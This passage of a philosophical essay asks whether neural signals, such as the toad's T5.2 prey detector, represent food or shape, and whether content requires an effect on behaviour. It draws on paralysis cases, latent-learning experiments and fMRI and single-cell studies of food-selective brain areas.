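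White strips also raise a problem for Neander. When a black strip moves lengthwise across a white background, toads aim at its front end, which makes sense if they are trying to catch a worm. When a white strip moves across a black background, they aim at its back end, and usually snap behind it and miss. Ewert explains that in both cases they aim where the light is getting dimmer. The visual system's function could therefore be to find front ends or to find places where the light dims, since these are the same place for dark prey on a pale background. The signal about the white strip is wrong if the function is to find front ends, but right if it is to find places where the light dims, even though the toad misses. Looking at the producer alone does not tell us which description to use.

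### Which correlation explains success

On Shea's account, a system has a "task function" if it reliably brings about some result and a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised its behaviour because of that result. A signal may correlate with many things, but its content comes from the correlation that explains the system's success at the task directly, not through a further correlation.

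Suppose the toad's task is to get food, and that 80 of every 100 worm-like things that pass it are edible. If it snaps at all of them and hits nine out of ten, it gets 72 meals. It gets nothing from the other 20, which might be leaves or twigs. The things it snapped at were all worm-like, so their shape can't explain why some snaps fed it and others didn't. Once we know that a snap was at food, learning that the food was worm-like tells us little more about whether the toad will benefit:

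P(benefit | snap at worm-like food) ≈ P(benefit | snap at food).

The T5.2 signal's correlation with worm-like shapes helps the toad only because those shapes correlate with food. The signal's correlation with food explains the toad's success more directly. If we apply Shea's account in this way, the signal means "food there", as it does on Millikan's account.

Shea can also give different contents to different stages of processing. Cells in the pretectal thalamus help the toad succeed because their firing correlates with how far an object extends across its path. Their signals could therefore be about shape, even though the T5.2 signal they help produce is about food. This would preserve much of what Neander wanted, since the contents at the earlier stages would explain how the toad tells a worm from an antiworm.

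However, the result depends on how we describe the toad's task. The toad gets food into its stomach, but it also reliably turns towards things that look like worms. If the task is turning, the shape and position of a strip of card explain why the toad turns towards it accurately, and the explanation doesn't involve food. Shea can reply that natural selection stabilised the turning because it led to food. But "food", "nutrients" and "small edible animal" might all explain that equally well. He accepts that content may be somewhat indeterminate, and argues that a good theory should allow the right amount of indeterminacy rather than remove it all.

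Ewert's strips, a real worm and a damaged toad together show how the theories differ. A real worm dragged sideways is food, but it moves like an antiworm.

| What the T5.2 cell fires at | "Food there" (Millikan, and probably Shea) | "Worm-like thing there" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| A card strip moving lengthwise, in a healthy toad | Mistaken | Correct |
| A card strip moving broadside, in a damaged toad | Mistaken | Mistaken |
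| A real worm that someone drags sideways, in a damaged toad | Correct | Mistaken |

Because of its brain damage, the toad in the last case gets a meal that a healthy toad would probably have missed. Either verdict seems defensible, because the signal was useful but came from a visual system that was not working properly.

### Can natural selection tell the difference?

To explain what a brain state represents, Millikan, Neander and Shea all rely to some extent on what natural selection favoured. Fodor thought this was hopeless. Suppose every small, dark, moving thing in the frog's ancestral pond was a fly. Then the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things, and the same frogs survived on either description. Fodor concluded that selection can't have favoured snapping at one over the other, and so can't determine which of the two the frog's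 signal represents.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that suggests a partial answer. It is a closed tube with balls of several sizes inside, and shelves across it with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. The smallest balls are green, and no others are. When a child shakes the tube, only green balls reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, and their colour makes no difference. Two descriptions can therefore pick out the same balls even though only one explains why they got through.

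In the same way, selection can rule out "fly or lead pellet" as the content of the frog's signal. The frog's ancestors never met a lead pellet. Every fly they caught was also a "fly or lead pellet", but it fed them because it was a fly. Selection can also rule out "worm" for the toad, if beetles and woodlice fed its ancestors just as well.

Sober's distinction does not help us choose between food and shape, because both made a difference to selection. The prey's shape triggered the ancestral toad's tongue strike, and the food kept the toad alive. Fodor seems to be right that we can't get a single content just by asking what selection favoured. But Millikan and Neander also say which part of the process gives a signal its content, and they disagree about whether it is the signal's use or its production. To settle that disagreement, we need to know why content should depend on one rather than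 the other.

### The kimu and the sunrise

In *Intentionality and Teleological Error* (1992), Paul Pietroski invented a species to show that what a state represents should not be determined by how it is used. The kimu are simple, colour-blind animals whose only predators, the snorfs, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu an internal state that occurs in response to red, along with a taste for red things. It climbs a hill every morning to look at the red sunrise, so it is never in the valley when the snorfs come. It has many descendants, and eventually all kimu climb the hill at dawn, though none of them could recognise a snorf.

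Climbing helped the kimu survive because it took them where there were no snorfs. On Millikan's theory, their internal state therefore seems to mean something like "no snorfs over there". If a kimu walks towards a red flag and a snorf eats it, the theory implies that the kimu was mistaken about snorfs, but surely it just saw something red and liked it. Pietroski thought that an animal could not have thoughts about snorfs if nothing it did depended on telling them apart from other things.

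Neander easily avoids this result, because the kimu's visual system has the function of responding to red. It is much less clear that Shea avoids it. The state's correlation with red explains the kimu's survival only because red things at dawn are up on the hill, away from the snorfs. Its correlation with the absence of snorfs explains the kimu's survival more directly, and the same reasoning made the toad's signal mean "food".

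A defender of Millikan could say that we are imagining ourselves in the kimu's place. We know what it is like to enjoy a red sunrise, so we find it natural to say the kimu does too. If we thought of it as a machine that went uphill in the mornings, we might have no clear opinion about what its state meant. This reply weakens the example a little, but Millikan's theory still gives the state a surprisingly definite content.

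I think a better reply is to ask what else the animal does about the thing its signal is supposed to represent. A toad follows its prey, fixes it with its eyes, snaps, gulps it down and wipes its mouth, and it presumably hunts less when it is full. Much of this behaviour makes sense only if the toad is trying to eat. The kimu do nothing else about snorfs, such as hiding from them, listening for them or becoming calmer when they go away. Having a goal requires, among other things, that something in the animal changes when it gets what it needs, and nothing in a kimu registers that it has escaped the snorfs. So we could say that the toad's signal is about food and still deny that the kimu's state is about snorfs.

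This reply adds a requirement to Millikan's theory and creates a problem for some of Dennett's examples. His primitive organisms that back away from every touch are more like the kimu than the toad. Backing away protects them from harm, but they may have no other way of dealing with harm and nothing that registers whether they have escaped it. Anyone who denies that the kimu's state is about snorfs should therefore hesitate to say that the touch signal is about danger.

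### Is there a fact to find?

For Dennett in 1965, content was only an interpretation of what a signal does. Someone who knows everything about how the T5.2 signal works and still asks what it really means may therefore be asking for something that does not exist. Dennett compares the neurologist to someone operating a computer. The operator interprets certain strings of digits as orders to add two numbers, but the computer does what its builders designed it to do with those digits without interpreting them. If the neurologist can't decide which content to assign, she can go back to the physical account without losing any facts. But Dennett thinks she would find it hard to come up with hypotheses to test if she never talked about content.

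Realists about content think there is a fact about what a state represents, whatever we find it useful to say. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, quotes Fodor's claim that "if aboutness is real, it must be really something else". Fodor meant that a state is about something because it has some property that we can describe without words like "about" or "means". If he is right, one of the proposals about the toad could be correct and the others wrong.

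Dennett later defended his view with the example of a vending machine. The machine accepts American quarters, and a Panamanian quarter-balboa sets off the same internal state. In the United States, this state is mistaken when someone puts in a quarter-balboa. After the machine has worked in Panama for years, the state seems to be mistaken when someone puts in a quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett explained that the owners now want it to accept a different coin. He thought natural selection plays a similar role for animals, and that what it selected a state for is also open to interpretation.

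Bennett, who considered himself an ally, thought the vending machine was a bad example. Its states depend on what its owners want now, but natural selection concerns how an animal came to be as it is. A vending machine also has no goal of its own. If its goal were to collect coins, it would have to do things that brought it coins, but it doesn't. So we might be able to say what counts as an error in an animal even if we can't do so for a vending machine.

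Bennett described an animal that catches flies and occasionally catches a piece of bark blown past by the wind. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly and is sometimes wrong, or that it always thinks it is getting "a fly or a piece of bark", or "something small and dark", and is always right. Dennett wanted to choose between these descriptions by asking why selection favoured the behaviour. Bennett suggested looking first at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways too but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have good reason to say that it wants flies and mistook the bark for one, even if we know nothing about its ancestors.

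His general rule is that we should attribute a content only when we need it to describe what a range of episodes have in common, as with his animal that seeks food in many different ways. If one kind of stimulus always sets off one kind of movement, we don't need to mention food. An untrained toad is close to this case, since a rule about length, width and direction of movement predicts most of what it will hunt. That rule works less well after hand-feeding. A hand and a worm look very different, but both have led to food, so we have more reason to mention food when we describe a trained toad.

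Bennett's rule also lets us use content to predict new behaviour as well as summarise what we have already seen. If an animal has run, swum and climbed to get food, we might predict that it will also dig for it. Bennett points out that this prediction needs support, because the earlier successes could have been a coincidence. Evolution can support it if the animal inherited its various mechanisms because they all helped its ancestors to get food, and so can learning, if the animal has found out for itself what digging achieves. Bennett thinks evolution can help make explanations reliable in this way, though he denies that we need it to choose a content.

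Bennett also thinks Dennett is more of a realist than he sounds. Dennett talks of a "stance" we can choose to take towards an animal, but he agrees that there is a fact about whether the animal's behaviour follows the right sort of pattern. Bennett and Dennett both deny that one answer must be correct when no evidence could settle whether an animal believes one thing or another.

Millikan is more of a realist, but she accepts that content can be imprecise. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she argues that what selection or learning favoured is often vague or ambiguous, but that most natural purposes, and most of the contents that depend on them, are definite within fairly narrow limits. When we say what an animal believes, we are guessing about the effects of its natural design, so we can be wrong. On this view, it could be a fact that the toad's signal is about food even if there was no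 fact about whether it was about "food" or "nutrients".

Another way to defend realism is to show that scientists need content to explain things. The philosopher Frances Egan has argued that content plays no role in scientific theorising. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, replies that it is crucial in some parts of neuroscience, such as research on how we recognise faces. He proposes that a state represents whatever it shares the most mutual information with, among the candidates that its function leaves open. Without that restriction, a visual signal would usually represent light on the retina. But on Heemskerk's account, a part's function depends on how it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The T5.2 signal will probably be about shapes if that capacity is telling shapes apart, but it could be about food if the capacity is finding food. A critic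 could say that the scientist's interests then determine what the signal represents.

I think Dennett has the better case on the choice between food and shape. Millikan and Neander can agree about what makes a T5.2 cell fire, what its firing makes the toad do, and why toads with such cells survived. They don't predict different recordings or behaviour. They are trying to explain different things, since "food there" helps explain why hunting keeps toads alive, and "worm-like thing there" helps explain how toads pick out what to hunt. It is hard to see what further discovery about an untrained toad would show that its signal had only one of these contents.

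Evidence still limits what we can say the state represents, and it could favour "food". Toads stop hunting a worm-like object if they see it repeatedly, but start again if the experimenter shows them an object of the same size with certain other patterns, so they can tell apart things that all count as worm-like. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that losing interest in this way may keep toads from repeatedly approaching leaves that move in the wind. But Ewert describes it as a form of learning that does not depend on association, so the toads may just be responding to repetition. A better test would be to let toads catch two kinds of moving object equally often, and make only one kind edible. If they gave up on the inedible kind and kept hunting the other, and did the same when the experimenter swapped the patterns, we would need to mention food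 to explain their behaviour.

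## Can a state represent food without affecting behaviour?

The toads in these experiments could hunt. A completely paralysed person can look at a loaf of bread, recognise it and want it, but cannot act to get it. Something in her brain must be about the loaf, yet this seems impossible if a brain state is about food only when it controls behaviour appropriate to food.

This objection challenges the third step of Dennett's argument, which says that the use that gives a signal its content must be control of action. It does not challenge the second step, because the paralysed person clearly does use what she sees. For example, she can wonder who left the loaf there or remember it tomorrow.

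### Paralysis

Dennett always took behaviour to include more than other people can see. His thesis rejected strict behaviourism partly because it ignored hidden physical events such as the firing of nerve cells. He compares strict behaviourism to a physics that describes brittleness only by when things break and leaves out their crystal structure. His own criterion requires only that a signal set up controls for behaviour that would be appropriate if nothing interfered. The brain of someone with an injured spinal cord can meet this criterion, because it can still prepare to reach for the bread even though the injury stops the signals from reaching her arm.

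*Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm* (2012), by Leigh Hochberg and colleagues, describes a woman who had lost the use of her arms and legs after a stroke. The researchers used signals from electrodes in the part of her brain that controls arm movements to steer a robotic arm. Years after the stroke, she used it to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink.

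A paralysed person can keep her dispositions to act. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain triggering conditions, as sugar tends to dissolve when put in water. Milligan (2007) suggests in *Whimsical Desires* that paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that do not lead to actions.

We need to limit what counts as a triggering condition. Otherwise, Milligan points out, he is already disposed to create universes, because he would create them if he turned into a god who creates universes. One limit, which he takes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994), is that a thing's triggering conditions can't include turning it into an agent. Without this limit, a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the opera, since it would applaud if someone assembled it into Milligan.

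Strawson's limit does not rule out enough for our purposes, because Dennett's animal with the idle food detector is already an agent. If a surgeon connected the detector to its jaw, the animal would eat whenever the detector fired. If the surgery counts as a triggering condition, the idle detector is disposed to produce eating, and Dennett can no longer use it as his main example. We should therefore say that a trigger can release a control the brain already has, but cannot build a new one. Milligan also thinks that Strawson's limit needs a further restriction on changes to existing agents.

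The robotic arm doesn't break this rule, even though Hochberg and colleagues did build something. They relied on brain activity that already varied with the movements the woman was trying to make, and she was the one who decided to reach for the coffee. With the idle detector, the surgeon would decide what the firing should do.

This reply is weaker when the damage extends to the brain. If a woman lost the brain areas that plan movement as well as the use of her muscles, the sight of bread could not set up controls for any movement. She might still see the bread and think about it. The criterion would have to count a signal's effects on thought to include her case.

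### A full stomach

An animal that has just eaten may look at a loaf and walk away. Its food signal fires but does not make it eat. One reply is that the signal is still linked to eating, because it would make the animal eat if the animal were hungry.

Hunger can be a trigger even though it is a change in the animal. Milligan says he is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, although he won't do so until he believes the opera is over, and coming to believe this is a change in him. But the reply requires the signal in the full animal to be the same one that would make it eat when hungry. An experimenter would need to check this, because some cells respond to food only when the animal is hungry.

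Philosophers have argued in a similar way about pain. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but are too proud to show it. The Royal Institute of Philosophy points out in an introductory discussion that someone can be disposed to behave in a certain way without doing so. In *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, Max Hocutt says that few behaviourists have claimed that everyone in pain must moan. Most have claimed only that a person's state of mind affects their dispositions to behave in some detectable way.

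We can look for such a difference by comparing two animals that have just eaten, one that can see a loaf and one that is facing a wall. If we made both hungry at once, perhaps by stimulating their hunger cells, only the first would be ready to go straight to the loaf.

We could also remove the loaf and wait until the animals became hungry naturally. This is a harder test, because the animals have to remember where the food was. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran a similar test in *An experimental test of the sign-gestalt theory of trial and error learning* (1946). They let rats that were thirsty but not hungry explore a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of one arm and food at the end of the other. When they later made the rats hungry instead of thirsty, the rats still went to the arm with the water. Other versions of the experiment had the opposite result. But even if the food made no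 lasting impression on these rats, they would presumably have eaten it if they had been hungry when they first found it. So a signal can be disposed to control behaviour when it occurs without leaving anything behind that could control behaviour later.

### Latent learning

The best-known experiment on learning that does not show in behaviour is Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik's *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). Most psychologists at the time thought that learning strengthened connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* compares this to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this view, an animal that has learned something should behave differently.

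Tolman and Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted how many blind alleys they entered. One group found food at the end every day, and a second group never did. A third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it every day after that.

The rats with regular food made fewer errors from day to day. The rats that never got any improved only slightly over 17 days. The third group did about as badly as the second through day 11, but according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, their errors dropped suddenly on day 12, and from then on they did as well as the regularly fed rats.

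On day 11, the third group got food only after finishing the maze, so the food could not affect their route until day 12. By then they had completed only one rewarded run, whereas the first group had needed many to become as good. The third group must therefore have learned much of the layout during the first ten days. Ormrod (2008) concludes that learning can occur without a change in behaviour.

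Tolman also concluded that animals can learn without reward, which is more doubtful. The rats that never found food still improved a little, and getting out of the maze may have rewarded them. But even if something rewarded the third group during the first ten days, those rats had learned far more than their behaviour showed.

The experiment refutes the view that a state represents the maze only if it is currently guiding the rat through the maze correctly. On day 10, an observer could not have distinguished the second group from the third by watching them run. But the experiment doesn't refute the view that a state only needs the capacity to control later behaviour, because the rats had that capacity. If a rat in the third group had died on the night of day 10, it would have known its way around the maze without ever using that capacity.

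A critic could say that the rats' later behaviour was only Tolman and Honzik's evidence of learning, not the learning itself. The experiment can't settle this, because we would expect the same curves whether knowing the maze consists in being able to use it or merely makes that ability possible.

### Knowledge that nobody uses

Most of what we notice never affects what we do. From a train, Anna sees a bakery in a town she will never visit, and by evening she has forgotten it. But if the train had broken down there and she had been hungry, she would have known where to go.

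The right disposition is harder to find for abstract knowledge. Suppose a historian learns that a monastery baked rye bread in 1340. She can't eat the bread, and knowing about it gives her no reason to look for any. But what she learned affects what she believes about the local harvest, which affects what she writes and which archive she visits next. Her belief is about food, although it leads to no behaviour we would ordinarily call food-related. For beliefs like hers, "appropriate to food" has to mean something like "appropriate if the monks did bake rye bread".

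Wimmer (2021) argues that someone can believe something without even being disposed to treat it as true in their reasoning. For example, a man in the bath might believe that he isn't reasoning about anything. He could never use this belief as a premise, because it would become false as soon as he started reasoning. Examples like this are a problem for anyone who wants to define belief in general, but less of a problem for Dennett's claim about food signals, which don't become false when the animal uses them.

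### The Weather Watchers

Strawson's Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures that live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather. They have sensations, thoughts and desires, so they might see dark clouds, expect rain and hope for sunshine. But they cannot act, and they have no disposition to act. Unlike paralysed people, they have nothing blocking their actions, because they were never built to act.

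They seem to show that a state can have content without being connected to action. Like the paralysed person, they threaten only the third step of Dennett's argument, since their perceptions affect their other thoughts. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson's story succeeds against the view that wanting something is a disposition to act. Milligan supports Strawson with desires that nobody could act on. In his example, a man wants his friend's theory about a substance on a distant planet to be true because he cares about his friend, though he can do nothing to make it true.

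We could say that the friend would act if he thought it would help, and that a Weather Watcher would dance for joy if it had legs. The first claim is at least arguable, although Strawson and Milligan both think it stretches the idea of a trigger too far. The second breaks the rule that a trigger can't build a new control.

Dennett (1994) refuses to take such cases seriously. In *Get Real*, he replies to two philosophers who had discussed a creature called Manthra, which has the inner processes of an ordinary mind but no control over behaviour. He compares it to a cow that gives birth to an exact copy of a shark. A biologist would not need to decide whether the offspring was a shark. Similarly, physicists rely on a regular connection between a magnet's internal structure and its attraction of iron. If they found something with the right structure that attracted nothing, they would have more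 important concerns than what to call it.

Dennett admits that we could have found structures in people's heads that caused their behaviour, and nearly identical ones doing nothing inside redwood trees. We would then have tried to explain what the structures had in common, and treated their effects on behaviour as secondary. He thinks we have found nothing of the kind and almost certainly never will.

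Dennett's reply is fair if his claim is about evolved brains. It's hard to see how natural selection could maintain an accurate picture of the weather in creatures that did nothing with it. But the reply doesn't answer someone who takes "only" to mean that content without action is impossible. Dennett doesn't have to make that stronger claim, and it seems he shouldn't.

But Strawson does not show that the stronger claim is false. He says the Weather Watchers have thoughts about the weather, and anyone who accepts the stronger claim will deny that they could. They will ask what would make one of the Weather Watchers' states about rain rather than dark patches in the sky. Strawson thinks experience is the most important thing about a mind, and he defines a "mental being" as one that can have experiences. He says that in doing so he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". Readers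 who share the intuition will probably find the Weather Watchers convincing.

The case is also weaker for food than for the weather. A rooted creature could perhaps have an experience as of something round and brown without being able to act on it. But looking a certain way doesn't make something food. If the creature lived on sunlight and had never seen anything eat, it is hard to see what could make its experience of a loaf an experience of food. It might work out that other creatures live on bread, and so have a thought about food, but it would have reached that thought by reasoning, not just by having a signal that fires at loaves.

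### Four versions of the criterion

How much we require of a food signal depends on which of these cases we want to allow. Each version of the requirement in the table also allows everything the version above it allows.

| Version | What the signal must do | What this version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | Help to produce behaviour appropriate to food now | An animal that is eating or approaching food |
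| Disposition | Be such that it would help to produce that behaviour if a trigger occurred or an obstacle went away | The animal that has just eaten; most paralysed people |
| Stored control | Leave a change that could help to produce it later | An animal that ignores food but remembers where it was |
| Effect on other states | Change other states that help to control action, through any number of steps | Someone who can't prepare a movement but whose other thoughts could still guide a choice; the historian |

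What Tolman and Honzik's rats saw in the first ten days meets the third version, if we replace food with the layout of the maze. The Weather Watchers' states don't meet any of the versions, because none of them helps to control action.

The first version is too strict. Dennett's 1969 wording covers the second and third, because it allows a signal to set up controls for a later response. The fourth is close to his view elsewhere that a signal can work by triggering, facilitating or inhibiting other signals.

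The fourth version requires a state's effects to help make the animal's behaviour appropriate to food. Having some effect isn't enough, because every firing in the brain uses energy and affects the local blood supply. Even the idle food detector therefore has some effect, which might eventually reach something that controls action. Suppose we hide bread in one of two boxes while the animal watches. If it later chooses the right box 80 per cent of the time when we leave the signal alone, and 50 per cent when we silence it, the signal was helping the animal choose correctly. If silencing the signal makes the animal choose more slowly but no less accurately, and changes nothing in any other test of how it deals with food, the signal has an effect but not one that makes it about food.

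So even the weakest version excludes the idle detector and a food cell whose output a surgeon has cut. It can be hard to show that this version excludes a particular signal, because we can't test the animal in every situation. Tracing the signal's connections and finding that they lead nowhere would be better evidence.

Some philosophers would weaken the criterion further. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to feel and think in certain ways as well as to act, which nobody could list in full. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these changes do not make the dispositional account of belief work. Even if they did, they would not help Dennett, because a criterion that the Weather Watchers can meet just by feeling hopeful about the clouds is no longer about action.

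### Seeing without noticing

Dretske thought that a visual experience need not even affect what someone believes. He had argued since 1969 that people can see things without noticing them, and he defended this against Dennett in *Differences That Make No Difference* (1994). If Betsy is looking for a thimble that is right in front of her, Dretske would say she sees it before she spots it. He would also say that if Sarah is looking at five fingers and someone hides one, her experience contains one finger fewer, even if she cannot say what has changed.

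Nothing in Betsy seems to use the signals from the thimble, which is an objection to the second step of Dennett's argument. Dennett replies that there is no important difference between a thimble she has not noticed and a child smirking behind her back. A camera obscura is a dark room with a pinhole that throws an image on the opposite wall. If he pulls a face in front of one, his face appears on the wall in full colour, but the room doesn't see him. A video camera that is switched on but not recording doesn't see him either. For Betsy to see the thimble, her brain has to respond to it in some way, if only by marking it as a blob worth another look.

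Dennett supports this with two experiments. In the first, John Grimes asked people to study photographs for a memory test and to press a button if they saw anything change. He altered the photographs while their eyes were jumping from one point to another. Most people did not press the button when two cowboys swapped heads, and about half missed a bright blue lake turning black. In the second, by Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark, two versions of a picture alternated with a brief blank screen between them. A large aeroplane repeatedly gained and lost an engine, and people could watch for half a minute without seeing the difference.

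On Dretske's view, these people's experiences changed even though they did not notice. Dennett thinks the change got no further than it does in the video camera. He accepts that people might guess better than chance whether a picture had changed, but says this would show only that their brains had kept some information unconsciously.

Dennett and Dretske were arguing about conscious experience, but a theory of content can accept unconscious representation. If a signal from the engine improves someone's guess, it has helped to control an appropriate action, so it meets the third version of the criterion. In *Nothing compares 2 views* (2004), Stephen Mitroff, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin later found that people who had missed a change could still do better than chance at picking out the object that had been there before. Their brains had kept more information than Dennett's comparison with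 the video camera suggests.

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske argued that signals that fade without affecting anything can still represent things, because the senses evolved to supply information and do so even when the animal ignores it. This seems reasonable if similar signals usually have some use. When the food cell fires and its signal dies out two cells later, we may as well say that it briefly represented food. But Dretske can say this only because other firings of the same cell do affect the animal's behaviour, whereas the idle detector's never do. Dennett's criterion is therefore more plausible as a requirement on kinds of signal than on every firing.

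### Bread in the cupboard

All these versions assume that we can say what behaviour a given state would produce. Holists about the mind deny this, because action depends on many states at once. Suppose three people believe that there is bread in the cupboard. One is hungry and opens the cupboard. Another is fasting and stays out of the kitchen. The third thinks the bread is mouldy and throws it away. A fourth person doesn't know about the bread, but opens the cupboard to get a cup. If no particular behaviour goes with the belief, it seems that behaviour can't be what makes it a belief about bread.

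This objection concerns the word "appropriate" in the third step, since an action is appropriate to a belief only given the person's desires and other beliefs. One reply is that behaviour gives content to the set of states as a whole. Owens (2014) argues that when we describe someone's beliefs and desires, we describe an overall pattern of dispositions, not a separate pattern for each state. Dennett also rejects the idea of one law for each belief. In his view, we are entitled to talk about beliefs because it lets us make a vast number of successful predictions, and any single prediction adds little support.

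Working out beliefs and desires together is a little like solving equations with two unknowns. If we know only that x + y = 10, x could be almost anything. If we also know that x − y = 4, x must be 7 and y 3. Similarly, someone who opens the cupboard might want bread or a cup. If she then takes out the loaf, ignores the cups and makes a sandwich, we can rule out most of the alternatives.

More observations may not always settle what she believes, because a different account of her beliefs might fit everything she does if we also change our account of her desires. For example, we could say that she believes there are pebbles in the cupboard and wants to eat pebbles. But bread normally causes the belief, and bread nourishes her. These facts don't depend on how we interpret her, so they limit how far we can change our account.

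Holists are right that we can't test a person's beliefs one at a time by looking for the behaviour specific to each. Their objection is much weaker for an organism with one signal and one response, such as one that engulfs whatever touches it. Most animals are somewhere in between. If a physiologist silences a signal in a frightened animal and its behaviour doesn't change, she should therefore repeat the test when the animal is calm and hungry before concluding that the signal does nothing.

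## Food-selective cells and brain areas: what recording and stimulation show

Neuroscientists can seldom silence a signal in a healthy person's brain. The strips of tissue that respond most clearly to pictures of food are on the underside of the brain, where a scanner can record their activity but magnetic pulses from outside the head cannot easily reach them. Most of what we know about these signals in people therefore comes from recording alone.

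### Food in the human visual cortex

The most important recordings are in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions in a scanner. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks nerve activity indirectly through changes in the blood supply. Each reading covers one voxel, a cube of brain 1.8 millimetres across. A voxel contains a great many nerve cells, so its reading can combine the activity of cells that respond to different things.

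Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, tried to unmix them. They arranged each person's readings in a table D, with a row for each picture and a column for each voxel, and looked for two smaller tables that would reproduce it:

D = RV + E.

R lists how strongly each of about 20 "components" responds to each picture, V lists how much each component contributes to each voxel, and E is the error that remains. No number in R or V can be negative. The analysis used no information about what the pictures showed or where the voxels were. Five components appeared consistently in all eight people. Four responded most to scenes, faces, writing and bodies respectively, and researchers already knew about these responses. The fifth responded most to food, which was a surprise because Kanwisher had helped to test for a food response in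 1999 and had concluded that there wasn't one.

Pictures of food have other things in common, such as warm colours and round shapes. But when Khosla and colleagues allowed statistically for colour, curvature and texture, the component's response still had a correlation of 0.58 with how prominent people judged the food to be. The best of the colour measures had a correlation of only 0.16 once they had allowed for food. Food in cool colours also produced a stronger response than other things in warm colours. Finally, they built a computer model that predicted the component's response to new pictures, and ran it on about 1.2 million of them. The 1,000 with the highest predicted response all contained food. (Nobody in a scanner looked at these pictures, so this last test is only as good as the model.)

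Two other groups found much the same thing in the same scans. Pennock, Racey and colleagues, in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, first looked for voxels that responded to strong colours. They found two strips in each half of the brain, one on either side of an area that responds to faces. Food predicted the activity of all four strips better than colour did, although colour had a smaller effect of its own. The six features they measured, including food and colour, together explained only 11 to 15 per cent of the variation in the strips' average responses.

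Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, labelled by hand the 1,000 pictures that the participants had in common, and found the same strips. All three groups used the same eight people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had studied different people. Jain and colleagues therefore scanned four new people, using 82 greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds. All four had areas near the face area that responded more to food than to faces, bodies, houses and words.

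It is less clear whether these areas respond to all food, or only to food. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, tested the component in six more people. It again responded more to photographs of food than to other photographs, in colour or in grey, and somewhat more to tabletops with food than to those without. But it responded no more to food cut out and placed on a white background than to other objects shown the same way. This may not contradict the results with grey pictures, since Jain and colleagues did not compare food with other small objects. It does suggest that the component responds partly to the setting of a meal. Jain and colleagues had also found differences within the food strips between close-ups and larger scenes, and between food alone and people eating together.

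Some of the response may also be to food as something we can pick up. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, showed 20 adults pictures of tools, animals and food that people eat with their hands. Food and tools both produced more activity than animals in similar parts of the brain. In one part of the left visual cortex, about 43 per cent of the area that responded to either food or tools responded to both. An area that responds more to both apples and hammers than to cats can still respond most to apples, so this overlap does not make the food strips tool areas. But the choice of comparison does affect what we call a "food area".

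Even if food is the normal source of the signal, we learn very little from these experiments about how the brain uses it. The people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had to say whether they had seen each picture before, but they did not have to find, choose or eat anything. Khosla and colleagues leave open how the component affects behaviour, and whether it represents the mere presence of food or its familiarity, appeal or calories. According to the McGovern Institute's *These neurons have food on the brain* (2022), they still hoped to find out which other parts of the brain the region communicates with.

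They do mention one patient whose case is relevant to whether the brain uses this component to recognise food. Brain damage had left him unable to see colours, and he had trouble recognising food on his plate. He could tell peas and bananas by their size and shape, but an omelette looked to him like a piece of meat. His brain had evidently used colour to recognise food, but the case does not show that it had used this component, since damage to other colour-processing areas could have had the same effect.

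*Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* (Bao and Gong, 2025) reports three food-selective regions in each of four macaques, and recordings from single cells in the middle region. Some cells, mostly in the deeper layers, were selective for food in realistic photographs, while others nearer the surface were selective for food cut out from its background. A brain scanner would average the responses of both kinds, which could help explain why cut-out food gives mixed results in people. To test whether these cells guide behaviour, experimenters could silence them and see whether the monkey still chooses a piece of fruit over a similar-looking toy.

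### Cells that respond to food only in hunger

The hypothalamus is much more directly involved in controlling eating. In the 1970s, Edmund Rolls and his colleagues recorded from single cells in the hypothalamus and a neighbouring region while monkeys looked at food and ate it. *Neurophysiology of feeding* reports that about 13 per cent of a sample of 764 cells responded to the sight or taste of food, or both, but only when the monkey was hungry.

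Burton, Rolls and Mora (1976), in *Effects of Hunger on the Responses of Neurons in the Lateral Hypothalamus*, gave monkeys glucose and judged how full they were by whether they rejected it. Cells in the lateral hypothalamus responded less and less as the monkeys filled up. Rolls, Judge and Sanghera (1977) found that cells in a part of the visual cortex kept responding to the same things after the monkeys had eaten their fill. The hypothalamic cells also began to respond to new objects when monkeys learned that these were food, but this learning did not affect the visual cortex cells.

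Some of the hypothalamic cells that responded to the sight of food stayed silent when a monkey grasped and ate food in the dark, so the cells were not simply driving the movements of eating. According to Critchley and Rolls (1996), a cell that had stopped responding to one food because the monkey had eaten so much of it might still respond to another, so the cells were not just registering hunger either. Their paper, *Hunger and satiety modify the responses of olfactory and visual neurons*, describes a similar change in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, in eight of nine cells that responded to the sight of food.

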